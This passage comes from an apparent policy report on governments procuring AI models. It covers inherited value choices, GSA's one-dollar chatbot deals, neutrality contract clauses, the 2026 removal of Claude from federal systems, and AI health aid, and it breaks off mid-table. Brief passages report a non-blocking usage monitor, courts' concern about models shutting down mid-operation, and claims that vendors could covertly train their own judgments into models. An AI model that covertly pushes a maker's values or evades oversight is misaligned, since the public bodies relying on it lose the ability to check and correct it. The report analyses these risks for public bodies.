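Much depends on whether the ministry has its own copy of the model, as it can with SEA-LION, or rents access to one.

| Inherited value choice | Who could correct it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tone, official place names, whether to mention appeals | The ministry, by system prompt | The prompt may not hold in every language or task |
| Stance on a known topic, such as immigration | A ministry with its own copy and skilled staff, by fine-tuning | Later training can undo it |
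| Unwanted refusals | The same ministry; otherwise the supplier | Fewer refusals may also mean more help with crime |
| A slant spread through the pretraining text | Mostly the base model's maker | Only the maker has the data, unless it published them |

The last row is not absolute. Continued pretraining can outweigh some of what came before, and a country with Singapore's resources can do it. But it can't find every cause of the model's behavior in 36 trillion tokens it has never seen. It could ask Alibaba to change the next Qwen, but Alibaba answers to Chinese regulators first. Switching to Gemma would remove that problem but bring in Google's choices. With Apertus, the ministry could search the training data for causes itself, but the model would be somewhat less capable.

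A ministry might never notice values that show up outside the conversations it thinks to test. Ozerov found that during routine tasks, some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. A clerk who asks for a drop-down list of countries is unlikely to read it as a political statement. Omissions are even harder to spot. If a model summarises complaints about the police slightly more briefly than complaints about rubbish collection, each summary looks fine on its own, and only a comparison of several hundred would reveal the difference.

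Changing the base model doesn't necessarily remove such habits. Suppose a ministry uses Alibaba's Qwen model for three years to write helpdesk answers, keeps the best 50,000, and trains a Swiss or American model on them. The ministry no longer uses Alibaba's model, but the new model learns from answers that reflect what Qwen tended to mention and leave out. The ministry's staff approved all of those answers, so they will probably regard the habits as their own.

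## Chatbots for US agencies at a dollar or less, and the rule on neutral models

Most public bodies rent a chatbot instead of running their own copy of a model. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the US federal government, began agreeing deals with the main AI companies that let agencies rent their chatbots for a dollar or less. Two weeks before the first of these deals, President Trump had ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. The prices affect how hard it becomes for agencies to leave a supplier, and the order affects which values a supplier's product may have.

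### The first prices and what replaced them

The deals are part of OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates with software makers on behalf of the whole government. Before that, each agency had mostly negotiated on its own through resellers. On 6 August GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, and OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025) described a one-year offer to everyone in the executive branch. On 12 August Anthropic offered Claude for $1 to all three branches of government, and on 21 August Google offered Gemini for 47 cents per agency. xAI's Grok and Perplexity followed at 42 and 25 cents, bringing the total price of all five to $3.14 per agency.

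These were chat products for staff to use directly. Press reports said the price did not include programming access, which an agency needs to build a model into its own software. According to MeriTalk's *GSA OneGov Lines Up $1 Pricing on ChatGPT for Feds*, OpenAI also included 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models, a user community for federal employees and introductory training.

For much of 2026, agencies didn't know what they would pay next. Carahsoft, the reseller for Claude, had said that both the offer and the access would end on 10 August. The deadline moved to 30 September, but in August GSA still had no public plan for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. The three companies then took different approaches. The current prices in this table come from GSA's *Buy SI* page, updated on 25 November 2026 ("SI" stands for super intelligence,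 GSA's new label for AI).

| Product | First price | Price in late November 2026 | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens | December 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 40% off tokens | January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |

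FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reported that OpenAI's new deal has no minimum order and waives a monthly fee of $15 per user. State, local and tribal governments can use it too, which extends the offer to about 23 million people. Anthropic kept its $1 price for an extra month and then switched to charging by use, although it was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon and the government removed Claude from some of its systems that year. Will's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (2026) reported that Google has extended its 47-cent price twice, most recently to 28 February 2027.

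Agencies that pay by the token can't easily predict their costs. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, cites the research firm Gartner, which attributes this to how little vendors reveal about counting and billing tokens. An analyst at Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. A percentage discount also protects an agency only as long as the list price doesn't rise. GSA calls the ChatGPT deal "stable, discounted pricing", but its announcement gives no ceiling for the list price.

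### Why a seller would charge a dollar

In their 2007 survey of the theory of switching costs, the economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe a common pattern of bargains followed by "ripoffs". Customers who would find it expensive to leave will pay more than new customers would, so sellers compete hard for new customers and accept early losses to win them. A very low first price therefore doesn't show that a seller is being generous or has made a mistake.

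Before OneGov, ChatGPT Enterprise cost agencies $191 per user a year, or $191,000 for 1,000 users, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. The example below uses that price for the second year, and its other numbers are invented. An agency with 1,000 users needs a chatbot for two years. Any seller spends $60 a year to serve each user. The agency can sign a two-year contract at a fixed $80 per user, or it can take a dollar offer with no promise about the second year.

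By the second year, moving to a rival would cost the agency $115 per user in retraining, testing and approvals, plus the rival's price of $80. Because that comes to $195 per user, the agency stays when its current seller asks for $191.

| | Agency pays, fixed contract | Agency pays, dollar offer | Seller's profit, fixed contract | Seller's profit, dollar offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $80,000 | $1 | $20,000 | −$59,999 |
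| Year 2 | $80,000 | $191,000 | $20,000 | $131,000 |
| **Both years** | **$160,000** | **$191,001** | **$40,000** | **$71,001** |

The seller earns $31,001 more from the dollar offer than from the fixed contract, and the agency pays the difference. An official who looks only at this year's budget will still choose the dollar offer.

If the seller charges as much as it can without losing the agency, the second-year price is roughly $80 plus the switching cost per user. The dollar offer then saves the agency money whenever switching costs less than $80 per user, and the seller still makes a profit over the two years if switching costs more than $40. So an agency that keeps its switching cost low can safely accept very cheap offers, and a contract term that lets it take its prompts and files elsewhere would help.

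Competition can also return the later profit to the buyer. If several sellers each expect to earn $71,001, they will compete for the contract, and since they can hardly charge less than a dollar, they may add free training or better support. If one seller gave away $71,001 of services that the agency would have bought anyway, the agency would do much better than under the fixed contract. Services it didn't need would save it nothing, and training in the seller's own product would make it more expensive to leave.

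The companies have not charged a high second price so far. The fee OpenAI waived would be $180 per user a year, close to the old subscription price, and agencies also get tokens at half price. Competition may be holding prices down, or the companies may still be trying to win customers. The better test will come when the ChatGPT and Claude deals expire around the end of 2028. By then agencies may find it harder to switch, because charging by the token suits software that calls a model automatically, and such software is more difficult to move to another provider than a chat window is.

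### Cheap trials and bargaining power

GSA has a good case for the first round of deals. It says agencies wanted to try new tools before starting a long purchasing process. Under the old price, an office with 1,000 staff had to commit $191,000 before it knew whether anyone would use the chatbot. At a dollar, a failed trial wastes little more than staff time, and the office can try several products at once. GSA also built USAi, a platform where agencies can compare models from different vendors, though agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of use.

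Buying together should also help. Laura Stanton, who then ran GSA's purchasing arm, argued that agencies lose leverage when each negotiates alone and ends up with different terms. FedScoop's *GSA’s OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* found that agency technology chiefs supported cheaper and simpler buying, though there was some confusion about how the programme works.

The claimed savings deserve more doubt. GSA says the AI deals saved about $1.4 billion, for tools available to some 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee, more than twice the old price of ChatGPT, so the figure is right only if agencies would otherwise have spent far more on chatbots than seems likely. Having access to the tools also doesn't mean using them, and OpenAI counts just over a million users across all levels of government. GSA had earlier advertised $3.1 billion in savings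 from its agreement with Microsoft, which Washington Technology's *GSA’s OneGov deals hype billions in savings* (2025) doubted. A year later, GSA put savings from the entire programme at $1.68 billion.

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the discounts used up the government's bargaining power. Federal purchasing rules already include a warning about sellers who bid below cost to win a contract. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote in March 2026, and she urged agencies to secure terms while they could still walk away. The autumn renewals turned out better than her warning implied, at least on price. Having five suppliers probably helped, but a second supplier gives an agency leverage only if its staff could work with that supplier's product.

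### What builds up around a default model

As an agency uses a default model, things build up around it that make switching to another less convenient. Some tie the agency to the supplier, and others preserve value choices even after the supplier has gone.

| What builds up | Tie to the supplier | Tie to values |
|---|---|---|
| Staff habits | Moderate, since people dislike learning a new product | Strong, since staff learn what an answer usually includes and stop asking for what the model refuses |
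| Prompt libraries | Weak to moderate, since the text is easy to copy but needs retesting | Strong, since prompts contain instructions about tone, warnings and priorities |
| Training courses | Moderate, and stronger if the supplier wrote them | Moderate, since courses teach which uses are proper |
| Security approvals | Strong, since a rival without approval can't start | None |
| Connected documents | Strong if the links and permissions work in only one product | Weak, unless the files include the model's own answers |
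| Old answers reused as templates | Weak | Strong, since staff copy what the answers mention and leave out |

Security approvals are the clearest example of increasing returns. GSA advises agencies to rely on approvals other agencies have already granted, which saves work but favours products already in wide use. GSA has tried to offset this by speeding up the federal security review for new AI products.

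Tillipman thinks habit matters more than technical barriers. "Most people just stay with whatever it is," she told a webinar in August, adding that she would cry if she had to delete the Claude account that holds her own projects. Taking a tool away can also push people towards unapproved tools. In a Thomson Reuters survey cited by FedScoop, 27 per cent of government professionals said they already used them.

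Changing suppliers has little effect on the last column. If the benefits office uses a standard prompt to make the chatbot treat questions about cash earnings as possible fraud, someone will probably paste it into the new model too, and honest claimants will still come under suspicion.

### The order and the budget office's memo

Trump signed the order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025. It was aimed at models with "ideological biases or social agendas", among which it counted diversity, equity and inclusion, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) explains. It set two principles for language models that agencies buy:

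- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the answers unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

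Under that last exception, a company can meet the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or evaluations, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the order. A model with a declared lean could in theory comply.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the principles into purchasing rules on 11 December 2025. Its memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires every new contract for a language model to include the principles. Agencies should also add them to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending a contract. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures and create a way for staff to report answers that break the principles. National security systems are exempt. Models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence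 are also exempt, though agencies are supposed to check these models before use.

To show compliance, a vendor has to supply at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its known risks, guidance for users, and a channel for complaints. Most large AI companies already publish similar material. For riskier uses, such as a chatbot that answers the public, an agency can also ask about system prompts, filters, test results and any changes the vendor made to satisfy another government's regulations. OMB tells agencies to avoid demanding the model's weights, meaning its parameters, and to make the requirements "material" to payment, so that an agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

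One test OMB suggests uses pairs of prompts. A tester asks the model for a letter in favour of raising unemployment benefit, then for one in favour of cutting it, and compares the two for length, warnings and refusals. If one letter is fluent and the other opens with a paragraph of caveats, the model leans to one side. The method works well for mirror-image requests but badly where the evidence favours one side, because an even-handed answer may then be less truthful, and OMB does not rank truthfulness and neutrality. It also misses most of the value choices that matter to a claimant, such as whether a chatbot mentions the hardship fund unasked, because they have no left-wing and right-wing versions to compare.

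### What agencies did after the deadline

The Department of Energy issued its clause on 8 May 2026, about two months late. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires more than OMB's minimum. Contractors must test for bias, check compliance again every year, and give written notice before a change that is likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. If the department finds systematic bias, the contractor must fix it at no extra cost, or the department can withhold payment. The order banned judgments that developers build in intentionally, and the department's clause also forbids a system to "systematically favor or disfavor" any viewpoint by default, whether or not anyone intended it. For now, the clause leaves out the contracts for running the department's sites and laboratories because it is difficult to apply to research.

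GSA took longer and produced a milder text. It published a draft in March and another in June, and the second drew more than 75 comments. A trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, objected that contractors who only resell or host a model cannot guarantee its neutrality, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). Palantir, which offers other companies' models on its own platform, asked GSA to withdraw the rule.

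The final clause took effect on 19 October. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA removed most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of a model at any time. Contractors have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful, so an agency's staff may use the altered model for a week before the agency learns of the change.

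The clause applies to the cheap chatbots through the Multiple Award Schedule, GSA's standing price list. GSA planned to add it to Schedule contracts in an update on 6 November, and where it applies, it overrides the vendor's own terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The original dollar deals came four months before OMB's memo, so their renewals were the natural time to add the new terms. The memo expires on 11 December 2027, a year before the new ChatGPT deal ends, unless OMB extends it.

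### Whose idea of neutral

Supporters of the rule argue, fairly, that a public office shouldn't pass on a company's politics to citizens. Before the rule, few agencies had any procedure for checking whether they did. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has doubts about GSA's clause but agrees that the government should test models for bias.

She objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which she told FedScoop "could mean very different things to different people". For example, if a caseworker asks a model to summarise the six-month unemployment rule, and the model adds that the rule may exclude women who took maternity leave, officials will disagree about whether that is a useful legal warning or an ideological aside, and the clause leaves the decision to whoever holds office.

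Critics have also called the rule too weak. Hickok (2026) points out that OMB lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. GSA can run its own tests, which partly addresses the first complaint. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Tillipman greeted the final clause with "Hallelujah" and took the changes as a sign of how unworkable the neutrality requirement had been. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the shorter text left less room for political misuse, though an official could still use it to coerce a vendor.

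The procedures in these clauses make it easier for agencies to correct a chatbot's values, whichever party is in power. Agencies mostly lacked this power when they signed up for a dollar. A later government that cared more about discrimination than about "woke" answers could use the same tests, reports and free repairs. It could also revoke the order in a day.

How much the rule locks one government's views into products used by others depends on how companies comply. Disclosing a system prompt, or writing a separate one for federal customers, doesn't affect other customers. It leaves the model itself unchanged and is easy to reverse. If a company instead changes the post-training of its main model, every customer gets the result, including a city council that disagrees with the president and a ministry abroad that had no say. Revoking the order would not undo that training. Outsiders can't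 easily tell which method a company has used, because the large companies keep most of their post-training data secret. OMB lets American agencies ask about changes made for foreign regulators, but a ministry in another country that rents the same model has no matching right to ask about changes made for Washington.

The separate prompt is cheaper and less likely to annoy other customers, so most companies probably prefer it. State and local governments are more likely than foreign ones to receive the version a company prepared for federal agencies, because they can buy ChatGPT and Claude through the same federal deals. They could write their own system prompts if the product allows it, but they would first have to notice a reason to do so.

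The strongest power GSA's clause gives federal agencies is the right to suspend a model at any time. An office whose staff already use two products can easily do this, but one that has spent a year building its prompts, courses and document links around a single chatbot would have to stop much of its work to use the same right.

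## The removal of Claude from US government systems in 2026

On 27 February 2026, before GSA's clause took effect, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude and Anthropic's other products because the company would not lift two limits on military use. The State Department moved its internal chatbot to a rival's model within days. The Pentagon, which had Claude in classified systems, took until early October to remove it.

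### Two limits and a demand

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it top secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

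In late 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated.

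The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that the military can't plan around a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that the limits covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military.

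Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about uses of Claude that may be legal but that Anthropic would not support, and each wanted to make the final decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either name it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without limits. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. Anthropic refused and was given the label.

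#### Limits on paper

Neither limit was built into the software, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It also could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Once a copy was running on a Pentagon system, the company could not alter it or shut it down. These details come from Anthropic's staff, but the government offered the court no evidence to contradict their account.

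The terms of use are therefore a separate layer, alongside the training, prompts and filters of the benefits office's chatbot. Changing them would have required Anthropic's signature but no engineering. Since Anthropic wouldn't sign, the Pentagon could remove the limits only by dropping the supplier, and its dependence on Claude kept it subject to a value choice it rejected.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had the opposite problem in 2025. The ordinary commercial version of Claude it was using refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners adjusted the service to suit the agency's work, and the CDC kept its supplier. The software itself caused this problem, but correcting it was easier because both sides wanted the change.

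### From the order to the last classified system

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump tells most agencies to stop at once and gives the Pentagon six months. GSA removes Claude from USAi, its platform for comparing models |
| 2 March | 3 | The State Department says its chatbot, StateChat, will use OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Treasury and the health department drop Claude |
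| 5 March | 6 | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives its units 180 days to remove Claude |
| 26 March | 27 | A federal judge in California suspends Trump's order |
| 8 June | 101 | The Pentagon is still testing replacements for classified systems |
| 27 August | 181 | The California judge rules for Anthropic on most of its claims. Trump's six months run out |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says about 90 per cent of the classified work has moved |
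| 25 September | 210 | An appeals court in Washington upholds a separate designation that keeps Claude out of military contracts |
| 5 October | 220 | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Claude |

The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). According to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), Michael gave his figure to reporters at a defence conference.

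The Pentagon overran both of its deadlines. The 180 days ended on 1 September, and the Pentagon finished removing Claude about five weeks later. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news site's summary of the BBC's report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

### Why a chatbot took days and other systems took months

StateChat is the State Department's chat interface to an AI model. When the department replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-4.1, employees could keep asking the same questions in the same product. They can usually cope if the new model words its answers differently or puts the caveats first. Staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had a little more to do, because the department asked them to move to another approved model by 6 March, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*.

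Several agencies were even faster because they only turned Claude off. The Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. The health department announced that it was disabling Claude while still asking staff to find out which work depended on Claude. Satter and Rozen reported for Reuters that the department pointed employees to ChatGPT and Gemini. Many agencies may already have had those products through the cheap OneGov deals.

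In an embedded system, other software reads the model's answers, and it often fails when an answer isn't in the form it expects. Suppose the benefits office's claims system calls a language model at 30 points, and at one of them the next program expects a date, an amount and one of five labels. The old model returned "label 3", but the new one writes "probably undeclared income", so the program can't process the claim. Someone has to rewrite the instructions at each point and test them on old files. If that takes four working days per point, one team needs 120 working days, or nearly six months.

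The Pentagon also had to approve each replacement. Before a new Claude model went into operational use, the department and its cloud providers tested it with prompts that imitated real work, then compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. A rival's model needs at least as much testing, because nobody has used it in that system. GenAI.mil gives some idea of how long it takes just to add a model. Officials announced in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join Gemini on the platform, and both arrived on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Nobody had to remove Claude first, because the dispute had kept it off the platform. Some of those nine months may have been spent on contracts rather than testing.

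The Pentagon could not turn Claude off until a replacement worked, because the United States went to war with Iran just after Trump's order. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. Sankar sells such systems, but if he is even roughly right, the Pentagon no longer had the staff in place to go back to the old method.

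The comparison between the two departments is imperfect because Trump gave most agencies no time and the Pentagon six months, and people tend to use the time they have. But the Pentagon missed even its longer deadline, under a defence secretary who had strong reasons to meet it, so much of the difference must come from the work itself.

#### When Maven moved

The best-known of the embedded systems is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the Pentagon uses to sort and analyse intelligence. On 10 September, Michael said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

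He gave no date, and he had a reason to make the move look easy because the department was still in court over the designation. The Pentagon was still testing replacements for classified systems in early June, so moving Maven probably took three months or more. Sankar says people who build AI applications pick their own models, so some parts of Maven may have switched models earlier than others.

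### What the replacements were like

The State Department's users got an older model, GPT-4.1, whose training data ended in May 2024, compared with June 2025 for the Claude model it replaced. Without a search tool or a supplied document, GPT-4.1 could not have identified the winner of the November 2024 US presidential election. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called the model outdated. The department had told staff that it would use GPT-4.1 "for now", which suggests that it took whatever was approved and available.

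Reports about the Pentagon are more positive, though they come from people with an interest in the outcome. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Sankar said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Neither gave test results. Users were also comparing models from the summer with a version of Claude they had last used months earlier, so a newer Claude might have brought some of the same improvement.

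One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a private Claude subscription at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on missing features. GenAI.mil had no programming access, so staff couldn't build agents on it or connect it to their email.

Michael conceded it was a mistake that "the Pentagon was solely reliant on one model", and it would have been one even without a dispute, because the leading model changes so often. The department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as models it can run itself, such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The next removal should therefore be quicker, but somebody will still have to rewrite and test the 30 points in the claims system unless the office has kept a second model working there.

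### What contractors had to do

Hegseth at first forbade anyone who did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. Lockheed Martin expected little trouble because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. But trade associations told the California court that their members faced terminated contracts and disrupted work, and that some had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Outside defence, one Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and worries.

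Contractors also didn't know what to do about work that Claude had already helped to produce. The Justice Department later narrowed the ban considerably, telling the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. A military system that doesn't use Claude could therefore still run code that Claude wrote. That may be harmless, but it resembles the case of the ministry that stopped using Qwen but kept its helpdesk answers.

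### Two courts and the return to civilian agencies

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the cases went to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, but stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

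Anthropic challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to pause the designation. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war. On 25 September two of the three judges upheld the designation and rejected Anthropic's claim of retaliation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

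This concern is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not shut down a deployed copy, unless the danger lies in how the company trains the model beforehand. The government's lawyers in California had moved towards that argument, saying Anthropic could secretly build its moral and political judgments into a future model, whatever the contract allowed. The experiments on post-training suggest that this is possible, and tests before deployment might miss it. But Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can inspect, so the Pentagon has the same problem with the models it chose instead.

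Civilian agencies could use Claude again after the first California ruling. Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation* lists 17 agencies that the ruling covered, including the Pentagon. GSA put Claude back on its price list and in its chat tool. On 6 April the government told the court that it had withdrawn its guidance against Anthropic and restored access, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

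A short ban can change an agency's default model for much longer than the ban lasts, because switching back takes work. The ruling allowed the State Department to return to Claude but did not require it to, and an employee who had rebuilt a custom assistant on GPT-4.1 in March would have had to rebuild it again. By April, the effort of switching favoured keeping Claude's replacement, just as it had favoured keeping Claude in February.

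The break was never quite complete, even in the military. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. Officials kept discussing joint work on Mythos through the summer, except for a few weeks in June when an export order restricted the model (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic", but Michael responded the next day that the company was still a supply chain risk (Curi, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, 2026).

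By late autumn, civilian agencies could buy Claude at GSA's discount, while the Pentagon had stopped using it and kept it out of military contracts. Palantir was still working with Anthropic in November (Constantin, 2026, *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic*).

### Who could do the same

The Pentagon was locked in to its supplier for a while. It kept using Claude for seven months after its leaders had called the company a threat to national security, because the burden of leaving at once would have been too great. The lock-in ended when someone with enough authority decided to accept that burden. In terms of Arthur's model, Trump lowered the value of one option by more than anything earlier adopters had built around it could offset.

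Few governments could repeat this removal. Trump could order every agency to act at the same time. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems within hours of the order, and Google and xAI were already working with the military. Amodei had offered several times to help with a handover, and Trump threatened criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help. A benefits ministry in a small country might have one approved model that works in its language, two engineers who understand the claims system, and no leverage over a foreign supplier. Replacing a deeply embedded system would probably take it about seven months at best, and it might not be able to afford the work.

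However, the Pentagon's systems were unusually hard to change. Most public bodies don't run their models on classified networks or replace them in wartime. For an office that uses its chatbot mainly through a chat window, StateChat is the better comparison.

#### When the limits leave with the supplier

The Pentagon saw the removal as a value correction, in which elected leaders and their appointees rejected a choice that a company had made for them. People who thought the two limits protected the public saw it as the loss of a safeguard. The removal was equally fast under either view, because a limit in a company's terms of use holds only as long as the customer needs that company, and competition among suppliers shortens that time.

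One of the limits partly survived. OpenAI had sought similar protections, and after criticism of its first agreement it announced an amendment to stop anyone from "intentionally" using its system to watch Americans within the US, as Satter and Rozen reported. But a ban on intentional surveillance doesn't obviously address one of Anthropic's concerns, which was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

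Lin's ruling gives other suppliers some protection from punishment for speaking out, but the appeals court accepted that a refusal to allow certain uses can justify excluding a company from military contracts. A supplier that wants military work may therefore ask for fewer limits. If most of them do, a later defence secretary who wanted a model with firm limits on surveillance would have to ask for them, because no supplier would offer them as standard.

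The choice is now made mainly through the Pentagon's own purchasing policy. In January 2026, before the break with Anthropic, Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include permission for "any lawful use". The order applies to whichever supplier the department picks. A successor could withdraw the order in a day, but would then have to renegotiate each contract signed under it.

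## AI systems delivered as aid and export packages

A health ministry in a poor country may get its first AI system as aid, from a foundation or company that also trains the staff and pays the early bills. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation launched one such programme, Horizon 1000. Governments also offer AI abroad. The United States promotes packages that bundle chips with models, and China offers training courses alongside models that anyone can download.

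### Horizon 1000

OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announces $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, with the goal of reaching 1,000 African primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. That averages $50,000 per clinic, but the announcement doesn't separate cash from the value of OpenAI's technology. The programme starts in Rwanda, which planned to test the tools in more than 50 clinics, according to Africanews (2026). *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Bill Gates named Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria as the next countries.

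The tools help health workers sort patients by urgency, plan follow-up visits, make referrals and look up medical information that agrees with national guidelines. OpenAI supplies the technology, and the Gates Foundation and the governments oversee its introduction, according to Zawya (2026). Rwanda already had its own platforms for following patients from first consultation to discharge, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (2026). These platforms should make it easier to change models later, provided the ministry also controls the link between its records and the model.

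The ministry's guidelines set the medical rules, but they don't cover every case. Suppose a nurse describes a child with a fever who is drinking normally but seems unusually tired. The model could suggest watching her at home overnight or sending her to a hospital three hours away. If its makers tuned its caution for users in rich countries, it may be more likely to suggest the hospital, because the trip is cheap for those users. For a family in a village, the trip may cost a week's income, but the child may die if an infection is missed. The ministry can't change OpenAI's post-training, and it can edit the system prompt only if its agreement allows that.

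Rwanda's community health workers have until now followed protocols of preset questions. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* notes that such questions limit what a worker can learn about a patient. But an advantage of these protocols is that an official can read the whole protocol and change a line of it.

The default language matters as much as the medical defaults. Few Rwandans speak English well. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan AI company Digital Umuganda, told the Associated Press that tools that don't work in Kinyarwanda would be "a serious barrier to effective care". OpenAI's announcement sets no language requirement. A nurse using a tool that works best in English has to translate, and her patients get worse advice if her English is poor.

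The announcement also does not specify who will pay once the $50 million is spent. Gates said in Davos that the sum was "just the beginning" and that Africans should have a free AI health adviser, but neither statement commits anyone to funding one.

### Who measures whether it works

OpenAI promised to judge Horizon 1000 by whether it improves care, but did not name an evaluator in its announcement. Two studies of another tool, AI Consult, show how much an evaluation's result depends on what it measures. Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, built AI Consult on an OpenAI model. The tool checks what a clinician types during a visit and warns only when it detects a possible error.

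| | Study by OpenAI and Penda | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
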